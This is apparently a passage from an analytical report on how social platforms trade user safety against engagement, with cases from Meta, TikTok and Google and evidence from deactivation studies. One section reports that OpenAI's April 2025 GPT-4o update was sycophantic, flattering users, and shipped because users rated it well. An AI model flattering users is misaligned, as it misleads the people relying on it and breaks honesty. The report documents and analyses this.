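| A restrains its feed | A: $5m, B: $5m | A: $3m, B: $6m |
| A pushes its feed | A: $6m, B: $3m | A: $4m, B: $4m |

If B restrains its feed, A earns $6 million by pushing and $5 million by holding back. If B pushes, A earns $4 million by pushing and $3 million by holding back. A earns more by pushing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore push and earn $4 million each, although they would have earned $5 million each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

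Real companies face the choice again and again, which can make restraint possible. Suppose each company promises to hold back until the other pushes, and then to push forever. A company that breaks the promise gains $1 million in the round before its rival reacts, then loses $1 million in every later round. If a dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars today, the promise holds when

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2

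If a round lasts a month, almost any company is patient enough to keep to an agreement, but breaches are hard to notice. Companies keep most ranking weights secret and change them often, so a rival might take a year to work out that one of them has broken the agreement. An agreement between competitors to make their products less engaging could also break competition law, and it would not bind newcomers.

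The numbers also hold only if pushing just moves time from one company to the other. If both push and their users give up another 20 million hours of sleep, work or television, each company earns $6 million minus the extra $1 million, or $5 million, the same as if both had held back. If users give up more time than that, both companies are better off pushing. They then face no dilemma, and the losses fall on users, who find it hard to leave unless their friends leave too.

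### Short video after TikTok

The spread of short-video feeds is a reasonable test of this game. TikTok became popular by showing full-screen clips from strangers, one after another, chosen by what it predicted would interest the viewer. India banned it in June 2020. Within a fortnight, Instagram introduced its own version, Reels, in India, and by August Reels was in more than 50 countries. YouTube began testing Shorts in India in September, and Snapchat launched Spotlight in November.

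In a prisoner's dilemma, a company should copy its rival even when copying costs it money, as long as not copying would cost more. Meta's behaviour fits this pattern. In February 2022, Zuckerberg told investors that Reels earned less than Meta's older formats for the same amount of viewing. He still promoted it, citing TikTok's rapid growth. That October, Meta said the shift to Reels was costing it more than $500 million a quarter.

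There is also good evidence that people shift their time between these companies' apps. In November 2025, US judge James Boasberg rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly, and found that TikTok and YouTube compete with its apps.

The evidence that the companies all ended up worse off is much weaker. Zuckerberg said that by the third quarter of 2025 Reels was bringing in more than $50 billion a year, Marketing Dive reported. Some of that money would have reached Meta anyway through adverts beside other posts. But Meta's total advertising revenue has kept growing quickly, with more adverts per person, which looks more like a market in which pushing for engagement creates extra viewing.

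So the dilemma explains the rush to copy TikTok better than it explains the result. Companies would welcome a rule binding all of them if they were trapped in a race that cost them money, but they have good reason to oppose it if the race is profitable. People may also simply like short videos, in which case companies would have copied TikTok even if the format did no harm.

### When restraint pays

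The game treats restraint as a loss for whoever tries it alone. Some long experiments have found the opposite.

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes Google's tests of how the adverts on its search pages changed people's habits. To separate what users had learned from the effect of the adverts they were currently seeing, the researchers used one design in which they showed two groups different adverts for a while and then gave both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from their earlier experience. People who had seen poor adverts learned to ignore adverts in general, and people who had seen good ones clicked more.

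Google then halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages. It expected to lose revenue at first but gain in the long run, as users learned that the remaining adverts were worth looking at.

Facebook's experiment with notifications, mentioned earlier, is closer to the problem of compulsive feeds. The company's analytics team described it in *Notifications: why less is more* (2022). One group of users received only the notifications that seemed most useful to them. They visited Facebook less at first, and a two-week test would have led the company to reject the idea. But after a year they were using the app more than people who had received the usual number of notifications.

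Slow reactions like this are common. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, randomly varied the number of adverts heard by almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, a music service. People who heard more adverts listened less, and the effect over 21 months was three times what a one-month test would have found. People don't abandon a service the first time it annoys them, and the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model may also need many bad experiences before it stops opening the app.

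The benefit of a gentler feed can be hard to see in time, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a feed earns $1 per user per month and loses 5% of its users each month, so each user is worth $20 in total. A gentler version earns 97 cents per user per month and loses 4.8% of its users each month, so each user is worth $20.21. The gentler feed is the better business, but its monthly revenue is lower for the first fifteen months.

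A two-week A/B test would easily detect the 3% fall in revenue. The difference in departures over those two weeks would be about one person in a thousand. With 100,000 people in each group, chance alone could quite easily produce a gap of that size, so whoever decides on the launch would see a definite loss of revenue and an uncertain improvement in retention. Longer tests have other problems, because people switch phones or delete the records that identify them, and they talk to friends in the other group. No test of existing users can count the people who never joined because they had heard bad things about the service.

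The gain is also small. If the company values money 2% less for each month it has to wait, the harsher feed is worth slightly more. A company that must raise money or list its shares within a year may be at least that impatient.

In some cases, no amount of patience would help. If people stay because their friends are there, few will leave over a bad feed, so improving it retains few extra users. If the feed mainly harms people who don't use it, such as the targets of a rumour, users have no reason to reward the company for improving it. And if the material is compulsive in the way Kleinberg and colleagues describe, removing it may shorten every visit without bringing people back more often.

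The two experiments on restraint offer limited evidence here. Google removed adverts, which few people seek out, and Facebook removed interruptions. Both companies expected or found that revenue or use would rise as a result. Removing posts that people stop to look at is a harder test, and the experiment that hid toxic text lasted only six weeks. Nobody knows whether its users would have returned to their old habits after a year or spent the time on TikTok.

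## How companies test safety changes that reduce engagement

Hiding or demoting posts that people stop to look at will often reduce engagement with a feed, at least at first. Large platforms usually run a test before deciding whether to accept that loss. A safety team proposes a change, such as demoting posts that a model predicts users will find upsetting, and engineers run an A/B test of it. They estimate the harm from surveys or from how often people see posts that break the rules, and they check the guardrail metrics. Executives then ship the change, ask for a weaker version or drop it.

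### A limit on lost engagement

At its simplest, a guardrail on engagement is this rule:

ship only if E ≤ L

E is the engagement lost in the test, and L is the most the company will accept losing. If E is greater than L, the company rejects the change regardless of how much harm it would prevent, because the rule doesn't include harm.

Suppose people visit a feed a billion times a day and see 50 million harmful posts on those visits. The company will accept a loss of up to 0.2% of visits, and its safety team tests two changes.

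| Change | Harmful views prevented per day | Visits lost per day | Share of visits lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 million | 2.5 million | 0.25% | Reject |
| Weak | 2 million | 1.5 million | 0.15% | Ship |

The company rejects the change that prevents ten times as much harm. That change also prevents eight harmful views for each visit lost, while the weaker one prevents 1.3.

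To weigh harm against engagement, the company would need one more number: k, the visits it would give up to prevent one harmful view. It would then ship a change if

k × harmful views prevented > visits lost

The strong change passes if k is more than 1/8, and the weak one only if k is more than 3/4. So a company that thinks the weak change is worth the lost engagement should favour the strong one even more. But few executives would want to write k down, because a lawyer might read it out in court.

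The limit also encourages teams to weaken their proposals. If the safety team applies the strong change at 80% of its strength, and both effects shrink in proportion, the feed loses exactly 0.2% of visits. The weaker change passes, but it allows 4 million more harmful views a day than the full-strength version would have.

Tests also have margins of error, so a company has to decide what to do when the result is unclear. If a test puts the loss at 0.1%, give or take 0.15 percentage points, the true loss could be zero or as high as 0.25%. A company that ships unless the loss is clearly above the limit will ship this change, but one that requires proof that the loss is below the limit won't. The estimate of harm is often even less certain, because serious harm is much rarer than visits, and a change that gets one user in a thousand out of a terrible feed barely affects any average.

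Executives can overrule a metric, and few companies publish their limits, so the rule is a simplification. Facebook came close to it in 2020.

### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" about posts that had reached a large audience. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reported from an internal summary that people then saw less objectionable material but also opened Facebook less often. Staff wrote that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," and tried again with a weaker demotion that covered more posts. The second version left more objectionable material in people's feeds, but visits and time spent didn't fall,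 and Facebook approved it.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. He also said that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority over such decisions. His first point is a narrow denial, since the staff wrote in their summary that the drop in visits was the reason for trying something else. Roose and colleagues didn't report the size of either effect, so outsiders can't work out how much harm Facebook was willing to leave in place for each visit it kept.

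Facebook also held back safety tools for reasons other than lost engagement. According to people who knew of the discussions, policy executives blocked a tool that would have told users when they had interacted with false news, and restricted another that demoted posts likely to attract hateful comments. They feared that both would mostly affect the political right. Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity division, disputed this, saying that the first tool had worked less well than hoped and that the second could punish publishers for their followers' comments.

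Zuckerberg had applied something like the engagement rule in April 2020. Facebook was cutting the boost for civic and health posts that it expected to spread through long chains of reshares. Staff wanted to do the same for every kind of post, partly because the software for recognising civic posts missed many of them in countries that Facebook classed as at risk. According to an internal memo reported by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was open to testing the wider change but would not launch it if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", the engagement measure behind the 2018 overhaul.

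Facebook replied that people will find ways to exploit any ranking formula, and that it had a team to find and reduce such problems. In August 2021, well over a year after the memo, it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

Instagram's test of hidden like counts is a weaker example. Instagram began the test in 2019, hoping that young people would feel less anxious and post more. The New York Times reported in 2021, from internal documents, that people interacted less with posts and adverts when the counts were hidden. It also reported that teenagers' social anxiety did not improve and that they did not share more photographs. In May 2021 Instagram gave everyone the option to hide the counts, saying that some people had found this helpful and others annoying. If the test found no benefit for teenagers, a company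 that cared only about their welfare might also have decided not to impose the change on everyone.

### Meta's revenue limit on action against scams

A company can also set its limit as an amount of money. Meta did this for scam adverts, according to Reuters articles from late 2025 included in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's ad personalisation makes the problem worse, because someone who clicks on a scam is likely to see more scams.

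In the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of about $90 billion. The manager in charge told staff to be cautious, because the limit also covered revenue lost when they blocked honest adverts by mistake. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

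Meta estimated in late 2024 that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts that carried a higher legal risk, such as those that impersonated a brand or a celebrity. If Meta had lost all the revenue from each advert it blocked, the team would have reached its limit after removing about 4% of them. It could have removed more, because Meta sells advertising space by auction and the next bidder would have taken some of the empty slots.

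Meta also banned an advertiser automatically only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more for their adverts. Meta aimed to make scams less profitable, and Stone said that tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. But Meta also earned more from each scam advert that still ran.

In the second half of 2024, a special Meta team working on adverts from China cut the share of the company's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned adverts from 19% to 9%. According to a document from late that year, Meta asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. He said Zuckerberg had told staff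 to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of banned adverts in a month. They proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of that, but first checked that colleagues in charge of advertising growth would not object. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

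Meta also disputes the larger estimates. It had projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue would come from scams and other banned adverts. Stone called that figure rough and too broad because it included many legitimate adverts. Meta still planned to reduce the share to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027, a gradual reduction it could budget for. By contrast, the team on Chinese adverts had halved its share in six months.

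### OpenAI's April 2025 update

A limit on how much engagement a change can lose can block a useful fix, but it won't block a harmful change that users like. OpenAI released such a change in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI ran automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, asked experienced staff to chat with it, and checked it for safety. It then gave the model to a small number of users and looked at how they rated it, which answers they preferred and how they used it. The safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

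OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and released the update, a decision it called "the wrong call" a week after completing the release.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a release. It said that testers' judgement alone could now block one, even when the user trial looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, improve its user trials, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

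A test for sycophancy is probably the most useful of these changes, because staff can set a pass mark before they know how popular the new version is. The promise to listen to testers is harder to rely on, because OpenAI's executives had already heard the testers' concerns in April and would still decide how much weight to give a vague complaint about a version that users preferred.

### TikTok's holdout

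In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending one video after another on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or break-ups. Tubefilter (2026) quotes the company as saying that a video might be fine by itself but a problem when clustered with similar ones. TikTok called such a cluster a "filter bubble".

By early 2022, 90% of TikTok's American users had the new protection. TikTok kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old feed as a holdout group. Olivia Carville revealed this in a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation in August 2026, which *The Headline Shook Me* reproduces. Her main source was a 14-page internal review from March 2023, now under a court seal. In it, TikTok staff wrote that the choice of users had been a "delicate balance" between safety and "the ability to measure impact on DAU [daily active users] and core metrics".

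The holdout group included a 16-year-old boy in New York. TikTok's system selected his account at random in late January 2022, and he died by suicide within a month. After Businessweek asked about his case in 2023, staff wrote that the protection had not applied to him "by design". They reviewed the 7,563 videos TikTok had served him in his last two weeks and found that 73% shared themes such as mental health struggles and sadness over relationships but were within the company's rules. Almost 10% broke its rules on suicide and self-harm.

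The review establishes that TikTok had a protection against this kind of repetition and withheld it from a boy whose feed was full of it, but we can't tell from the review whether the protection would have saved his life. The blog post *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* (Pixel Envy) points out in TikTok's favour that people on the newer feed probably saw depressing videos too.

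TikTok told Businessweek that the test was a routine check that safety changes were working as intended, and that it has since refined how it runs such tests. In 2023, a congressional committee asked the company to list every case in which an A/B test harmed users. TikTok replied that its content rules also applied during tests, and didn't mention this test.

The size of the holdout group is hard to justify on safety grounds. Suppose that one user in 10,000 on the old feed fell into a filter bubble each week, and that the protection halved that rate. TikTok could then expect 36 cases a week in a holdout group of 360,000 people, and 18 among the same number of protected users. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. If one user in 100 fell into a bubble, about 10,000 people would be more than enough to detect the effect.

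Detecting small changes in daily use takes far more people. If half of all users open the app on a given day, a company can measure the effect on that share to within about 0.03 percentage points with a holdout group of 15 million, and to within about 0.25 points with a group of 150,000. So unless filter bubbles were extremely rare, most of the 15 million people made the engagement measurement more precise but weren't needed to answer the safety question. TikTok may have had other reasons for choosing such a large group, such as using it for several measurements, but its staff's remark about daily users fits the explanation that it wanted to detect small changes in engagement.

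The review recommended cutting the group to less than 1% of users and reducing each person's time in it from 6–12 months to seven days. An update in the same document warned that a group one-tenth the size still left at least 1.8 million Americans at risk.

TikTok had already released the protection to most users, so this is not a known case of a company rejecting a fix because it reduced engagement too much. TikTok hasn't published the results, which Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal requested in an August 2026 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked whether the company had ever dropped or significantly changed a safety feature after finding that it could affect engagement.

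### Safety tools that did nothing

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave a non-working version of its Algo Refresh tool to thousands of people who tried to use it, including children and teenagers. The tool lets users reset their recommendations, for example when they want to get away from upsetting videos. People given the non-working version allegedly believed they had reset their feeds, but their recommendations stayed the same. TikTok allegedly compared them with people who had the working tool to find out how long each group stayed on the app and how advertising revenue changed. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, reported these claims when a judge unsealed them in October.

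According to New York's lawsuit, a TikTok product manager objected in an internal chat to using a placebo group to test a feature that TikTok told users would reset their recommendations. The manager wrote that the feature was about "algorithm transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". New York also alleges that even the working version changed recommendations only temporarily.

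TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. It said in a statement that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to understand how they work in the real world. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok has confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep the original version of a feed during a test. TikTok denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. A judge refused to dismiss New York's original suit in May 2025 (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025), but that ruling came before these allegations and did not decide whether TikTok had broken the law.

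People who press a reset button are probably unhappier with their feeds than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Giving a placebo button to some of the people who press it solves that problem. But TikTok could have solved it without deceiving anyone, by telling everyone that the reset would take effect within a week and choosing each person's day at random. For a few days, it could then have compared people who were still waiting with people whose feeds had already changed.

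The deception itself could also do harm. Users who wrongly believe a reset has worked may conclude that nothing will help, when they might otherwise have tried another setting, unfollowed some accounts or deleted the app.

### When a holdout is acceptable

Companies are right that they need comparisons to tell whether a fix helps, does nothing or causes harm. Instagram's hidden like counts did not ease teenagers' anxiety, and the researchers who hid toxic posts found that people's symptoms got worse. TikTok's protection could also have backfired by hiding videos in which people described recovering from depression. Even the two senators accept that testing whether a safety feature works is common practice.

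Medical researchers face the same problem when they give some patients a new drug and others a placebo. The usual justification is that nobody yet knows which group will do better. Patients also agree to take part knowing they may get the placebo, and researchers can stop a trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. TikTok's users had no such choice, and many of them were children. TikTok also can't have had very strong doubts about the protection, since it had already given it to nine users in ten.

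A company can still test a protection without asking every user for consent if the risk is small and the test is designed to answer a question about safety. It should withhold the protection from no more people, and for no longer, than that question requires. It should also monitor their feeds and give them the protection as soon as something goes wrong. A former team leader on TikTok's safety staff, who hadn't known about the experiment, told Businessweek that such tests are common but that this group was much too large. He said TikTok should have left out minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos.

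If a company leaves minors out of a test, it won't know how well the protection works for them. A staggered release, in which everyone gets the protection within days but in random order, would provide some of that evidence. Automated accounts could provide more without exposing anyone. The Wall Street Journal used more than 100 of them to study TikTok in 2021. One lingered on posts about depression, and within about 36 minutes 93% of the videos in its feed were about sadness. TikTok could have run similar accounts on both versions of its feed and compared the results the same day, although software can only imitate how a distressed teenager would react.

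These methods are less useful for measuring a lasting effect on daily users, which may take months to appear. A company can measure that kind of effect by withholding an ordinary change, such as a new layout, from a holdout group. If it insists on doing the same with a protection against suicide content, it should be able to say how large a loss of users would make it remove the protection.

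## What companies' own research found and what they did with it

Companies have tested individual safety features and have also tried to measure harm directly, by surveying users or paying some of them to stop using a service. Meta seems to have done more of this research than its rivals, and most of it became public only through leaks and lawsuits. Lawyers pick documents that hurt the other side, so the studies outsiders know about probably show more harm than the average one.

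### Instagram's research on teenagers

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook slides about teenagers' mental health, which came from Frances Haugen, a former employee. One slide was headlined "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Haugen's disclosures included 19 of the company's studies on teenagers' mental health, according to Harvard's Shorenstein Center.

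The figure came from a 2019 survey of Instagram users in six countries. Researchers asked each person about six problems, picked at random from a list of 22 that included loneliness, poor sleep and unhappiness with their body. People who reported having one or more of the six in the past month then got detailed questions about one they had reported, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse.

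Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, objected in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the figure described only girls who already had concerns about their bodies. About a third of these girls said Instagram made things worse, 22% said it made them better, and the rest saw no difference. Facebook disclosed in its *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* that fewer than 150 teenage girls had answered these questions. With 150 answers, chance alone could move the result by seven or eight percentage points either way, and the sample wasn't random.

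Raychoudhury also stressed that on the other 11 problems on the slide, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Among lonely girls, for example, 51% said it made things better and 13% said worse. But if the survey was too weak to show that Instagram caused harm, as Facebook said, it was also too weak to show a benefit, because a lonely girl doesn't know how lonely she would have been without Instagram.

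A second study combined focus groups of 40 struggling teenagers with a survey of about 2,600 in the United States and Britain. The Journal reported that 6% of the American teenagers with suicidal thoughts, and 13% of the British ones, traced those thoughts to Instagram. Raychoudhury put the figure at about 1% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 26 people. The two accounts are consistent because most of the teenagers surveyed had no suicidal thoughts.

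Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the Journal that he was "very proud of this research". Facebook then published the slides with notes on their flaws, calling one of its researchers' headlines "myopic". *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), from American school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, quotes a researcher's reaction: "they're absolutely throwing us under the bus and making us sound incompetent". The notes are mostly right about the statistics, but the team had wanted to know which struggling users needed help, and a survey can be good enough for that even if it doesn't prove what made them unhappy.

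### A survey of bad experiences

Instagram's next big survey covered things users had seen or received, which people can report more reliably than what caused their moods. In the summer of 2021, researchers sent the survey, called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), to a random sample of users around the world, and roughly a quarter of a million replied. Each person answered questions about five of 22 problems (Instagram, 2024), and just over half had experienced at least one of their five in the past week.

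Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* reports that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received an unwanted sexual advance on the platform in the previous week. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) puts the figure for unwanted nudity at 19%. The school districts add that 8.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. Girls were nearly twice as likely as boys to have felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts (27.4% against 14.6%), while boys were more often bullied.

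The researchers also compared ordinary users with a holdout group that had not received the wellbeing teams' changes from the first half of the year. They planned the sample to detect a difference of one percentage point. Ordinary users were less likely to report disturbing violence or trouble posting, but more likely to report worry about privacy. The researchers found no significant difference in the other problems they compared. By this survey's measure, six months of safety work had therefore made little difference to what most users experienced.

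The districts accuse Meta of misleading the public, because its published reports put suicide and self-harm material at no more than 0.05% of views, while 6.7% of people in the survey had come across it in a week. But a small share of views can reach many people. If 0.05% of views are harmful and someone sees 140 posts in a week, the chance of at least one harmful view is about 7%. The survey also counted posts that users found disturbing but Meta's rules allowed. Both figures could be accurate, but a parent would probably find the survey figure more useful.

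Meta didn't publish the survey. According to Claims Journal, Mosseri said in a deposition that the company does not generally share survey results and that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". People do misremember dates, and a third of respondents left before the question about age. But someone who gets an unwanted sexual message is often the only person who knows it was unwanted, so a company has no obvious substitute for these reports. The slides became public in January 2024 as an exhibit in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta.

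### Late nights and recommendations to adults

In that lawsuit, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court cites an August 2022 Meta presentation called "Late Night Use" in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Meta's researchers estimated that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at times likely to displace sleep.

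Meta's researchers had earlier counted people's Facebook use as problematic if they reported that, "very often" or "all the time", they felt guilty or out of control and their use also harmed their sleep, relationships, parenting or productivity. The researchers then looked for behaviour associated with these answers, such as frequent checking and late-night scrolling. The 18.3% estimate is about this kind of behaviour, so it isn't a count of teenagers with an addiction.

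Earlier estimates varied widely. According to the school districts' brief, a 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users classed 3.1% as severe cases and another 55% as mild. Meta published the 3.1% as an upper bound and left out the mild cases. A year later, its researchers asked new questions of 42,000 people in several countries and got 12.5%, which the districts say Meta never published. The estimates covered different apps and age groups and used different definitions, so they aren't evidence that the problem grew, but they do show how much a company can change its headline figure by choosing what counts as a case.

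Engineers could have used the brief's finding that two-thirds of teenagers with problematic late-night use started a session from a notification. Some of them would have opened Instagram anyway, but Meta could have found out how many by switching off night-time notifications for a random group.

The court also describes a 2019 internal study of adults' inappropriate contact with children. Meta's researchers found that people who followed minors' accounts received recommendations for similar accounts, and that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In a 2020 chat, an employee attributed 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors to the "People You May Know" feature, but gave no method for the figure. The 2019 finding is what one would expect from the ranking described earlier. A system can predict whom a user will want to follow without accounting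 for the reason, so it recommends minors' accounts to predators who show an interest in them.

The court found that Meta's recommendations worked in this way and had contributed to harm in New Mexico. This evidence doesn't depend on the difficult question of whether Instagram causes depression, since an adult's unwanted approach to a child is harmful in itself. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the company remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers and would keep defending itself against what it called misrepresentations of the facts.

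### TikTok's research on compulsive use

TikTok's research became public by accident in October 2024, when reporters found they could read the blacked-out parts of a complaint by Kentucky's attorney general. KERA News (2024) reported that, according to the research, young people could start to form a habit after watching 260 videos, which state authorities said could take as little as 35 minutes.

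That is about eight seconds per video. At an average of 20 seconds each, 260 videos would take nearly an hour and a half. The school districts' account of the same research refers to 260 videos in a user's first week. A threshold like this may also reflect differences between users, since people who love the app will watch more videos in their first week and are more likely to stay. It is therefore weak evidence that reaching 260 videos changes users.

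TikTok's safety staff wrote more bluntly, in a 2021 analysis quoted in the brief, that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" and that it correlated with anxiety and with poorer memory and empathy. The correlation could run either way, because anxious people may scroll more. But the staff also concluded that users needed better tools to manage their use, which didn't require proof that compulsive use caused these problems.

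TikTok's main tool for limiting teenagers' screen time was a prompt that appeared by default after they had used the app for 60 minutes in a day. In a test, average use fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, or about 1.4%. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports Kentucky's allegations that TikTok's first measure of the tool's success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and that less screen time was not among the measures. TikTok also allegedly planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%.

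If that is right, the tool did what the company wanted. TikTok replied that the complaint used misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. Half the teenagers in TikTok's own focus groups wanted a limit they couldn't ignore, according to the districts, but the company released one that a teenager could get past with a four-digit code. A gentle reminder may still help some people without changing the average.

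### Project Mercury

A deactivation experiment can give a company a better idea of how its users would feel without its service, which it can't learn from surveys. Researchers pay randomly chosen people to stop using the service and compare them with people who carry on.

In late 2019, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to design an experiment called Project Mercury. Meta planned to ask some people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to combine surveys with records of what they did on their phones. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and said they compared themselves with others less. Meta then ended the project. The number of participants and the size of the effects are not public, so the pilots are weak evidence on their own.

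Meta staff blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether that could explain all of it. Another employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta told Carrier Management that it had stopped the study because its method was flawed. Andy Stone, the company's spokesman, wrote in a post quoted by Morris in *Allegations against Meta* that the people who felt better after quitting were those who already thought Facebook was bad for them.

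The districts also allege that Meta lied to Congress. In December 2020 Facebook answered "No" to a Senate question about whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression. Mercury only weakly supports this accusation, since nothing public shows that the pilots included teenage girls. But Facebook had spent the previous year surveying teenagers about exactly this, and its one-word answer didn't mention those surveys.

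### Could expectations explain the result?

Stone correctly said that outside deactivation studies show the same effect as Mercury. In the best-known one, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid some of more than 1,600 American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), a much larger team, also led by Allcott, compared people who left one of the two apps for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election with people who left for only the first week.

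| Experiment | Participants | Time off | Average improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | More than 1,600 | Four weeks | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | Six weeks | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | Six weeks | 0.041 |

The first row covers a broad index of wellbeing, and the other two cover happiness, depression and anxiety. All three effects are small but in the same direction as Mercury's.

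People who leave Facebook know they have left, so their expectations could account for some of this. Someone who has read that Facebook is bad for people may feel virtuous after quitting and answer the survey accordingly. The problem with Stone's version is that if Facebook does make some people unhappy, many of them will have noticed, so the people who believe it is bad for them should benefit most from leaving. Similarly, people who think coffee keeps them awake often sleep better without it, often because the coffee was keeping them awake.

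Some of the evidence is hard to explain by people giving polite answers to surveys. In the 2018 experiment, people who had taken a break from Facebook used it over a fifth less in the weeks afterwards, when they were no longer being paid to stay away. They may have liked life without it, or they may have lost the habit. In the 2020 experiments, the benefit of leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram came mainly from women under 25. A general belief that social media is bad wouldn't predict that pattern, but young women have heard more than most people about Instagram's effect on young women, which may have influenced their answers.

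A better test would record participants' beliefs beforehand and then tell different groups different things about what the researchers expected. If those who expected no benefit also improved, Meta's explanation would be hard to defend. Meta could have added this test to Mercury instead of ending the study. Expectations may have enlarged the effect, but there is no good reason to think they produced all of it.

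Meta did take part in some research of this kind. It helped run the 2020 experiments, in which academics had the final say over what to publish, so it had much less freedom to drop them once the results came in.

### Small averages and large harms

An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of the wellbeing scale to about the 52nd percentile. Few people would notice such a change in themselves, but it can matter across a large population. If 15% of users have serious symptoms of depression and everyone improves by that amount, the share falls to about 13.6%, or 14,000 fewer people in every million.

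The same average could also come from a few people improving a lot. If 5% of users improve by 1.2 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for any treatment, and nobody else changes, the average is again 0.06. Or a larger group may benefit from leaving while others get worse because they lose touch with friends. The right response depends on which of these is happening, and we can't tell that from the average. If the harm is concentrated in a small group, a company could protect that group and leave the service as it is for everyone else.

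In the 2020 study, young women who left Instagram improved by about 0.11, which hints that the effect may be concentrated in some groups. The researchers presented this result as exploratory, since checking enough subgroups will turn up some that stand out by chance. Neither study included anyone under 18. Both removed individuals from a service their friends kept using, so they can't show what would happen if a whole school left together.

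Deactivating Facebook removes the feed, messages, friends' photographs and adverts all at once, so it can't show the effect of replacing only the ranking objective. Companies are in the best position to measure that effect, because they can change the feed for millions of people without taking anything else away.

### The dispute over teenagers

Researchers disagree about how far social media explains the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. The strongest recent case for harm is Haidt and Rausch's *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026). They first ask whether social media is reasonably safe for children, which they call the product safety question. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* describes how they treat this question as a mock civil trial with seven lines of evidence, three on direct harm and four on anxiety and depression. They have also catalogued 31 internal Meta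 studies. They conclude from all this evidence that the harm is widespread enough to affect whole populations.

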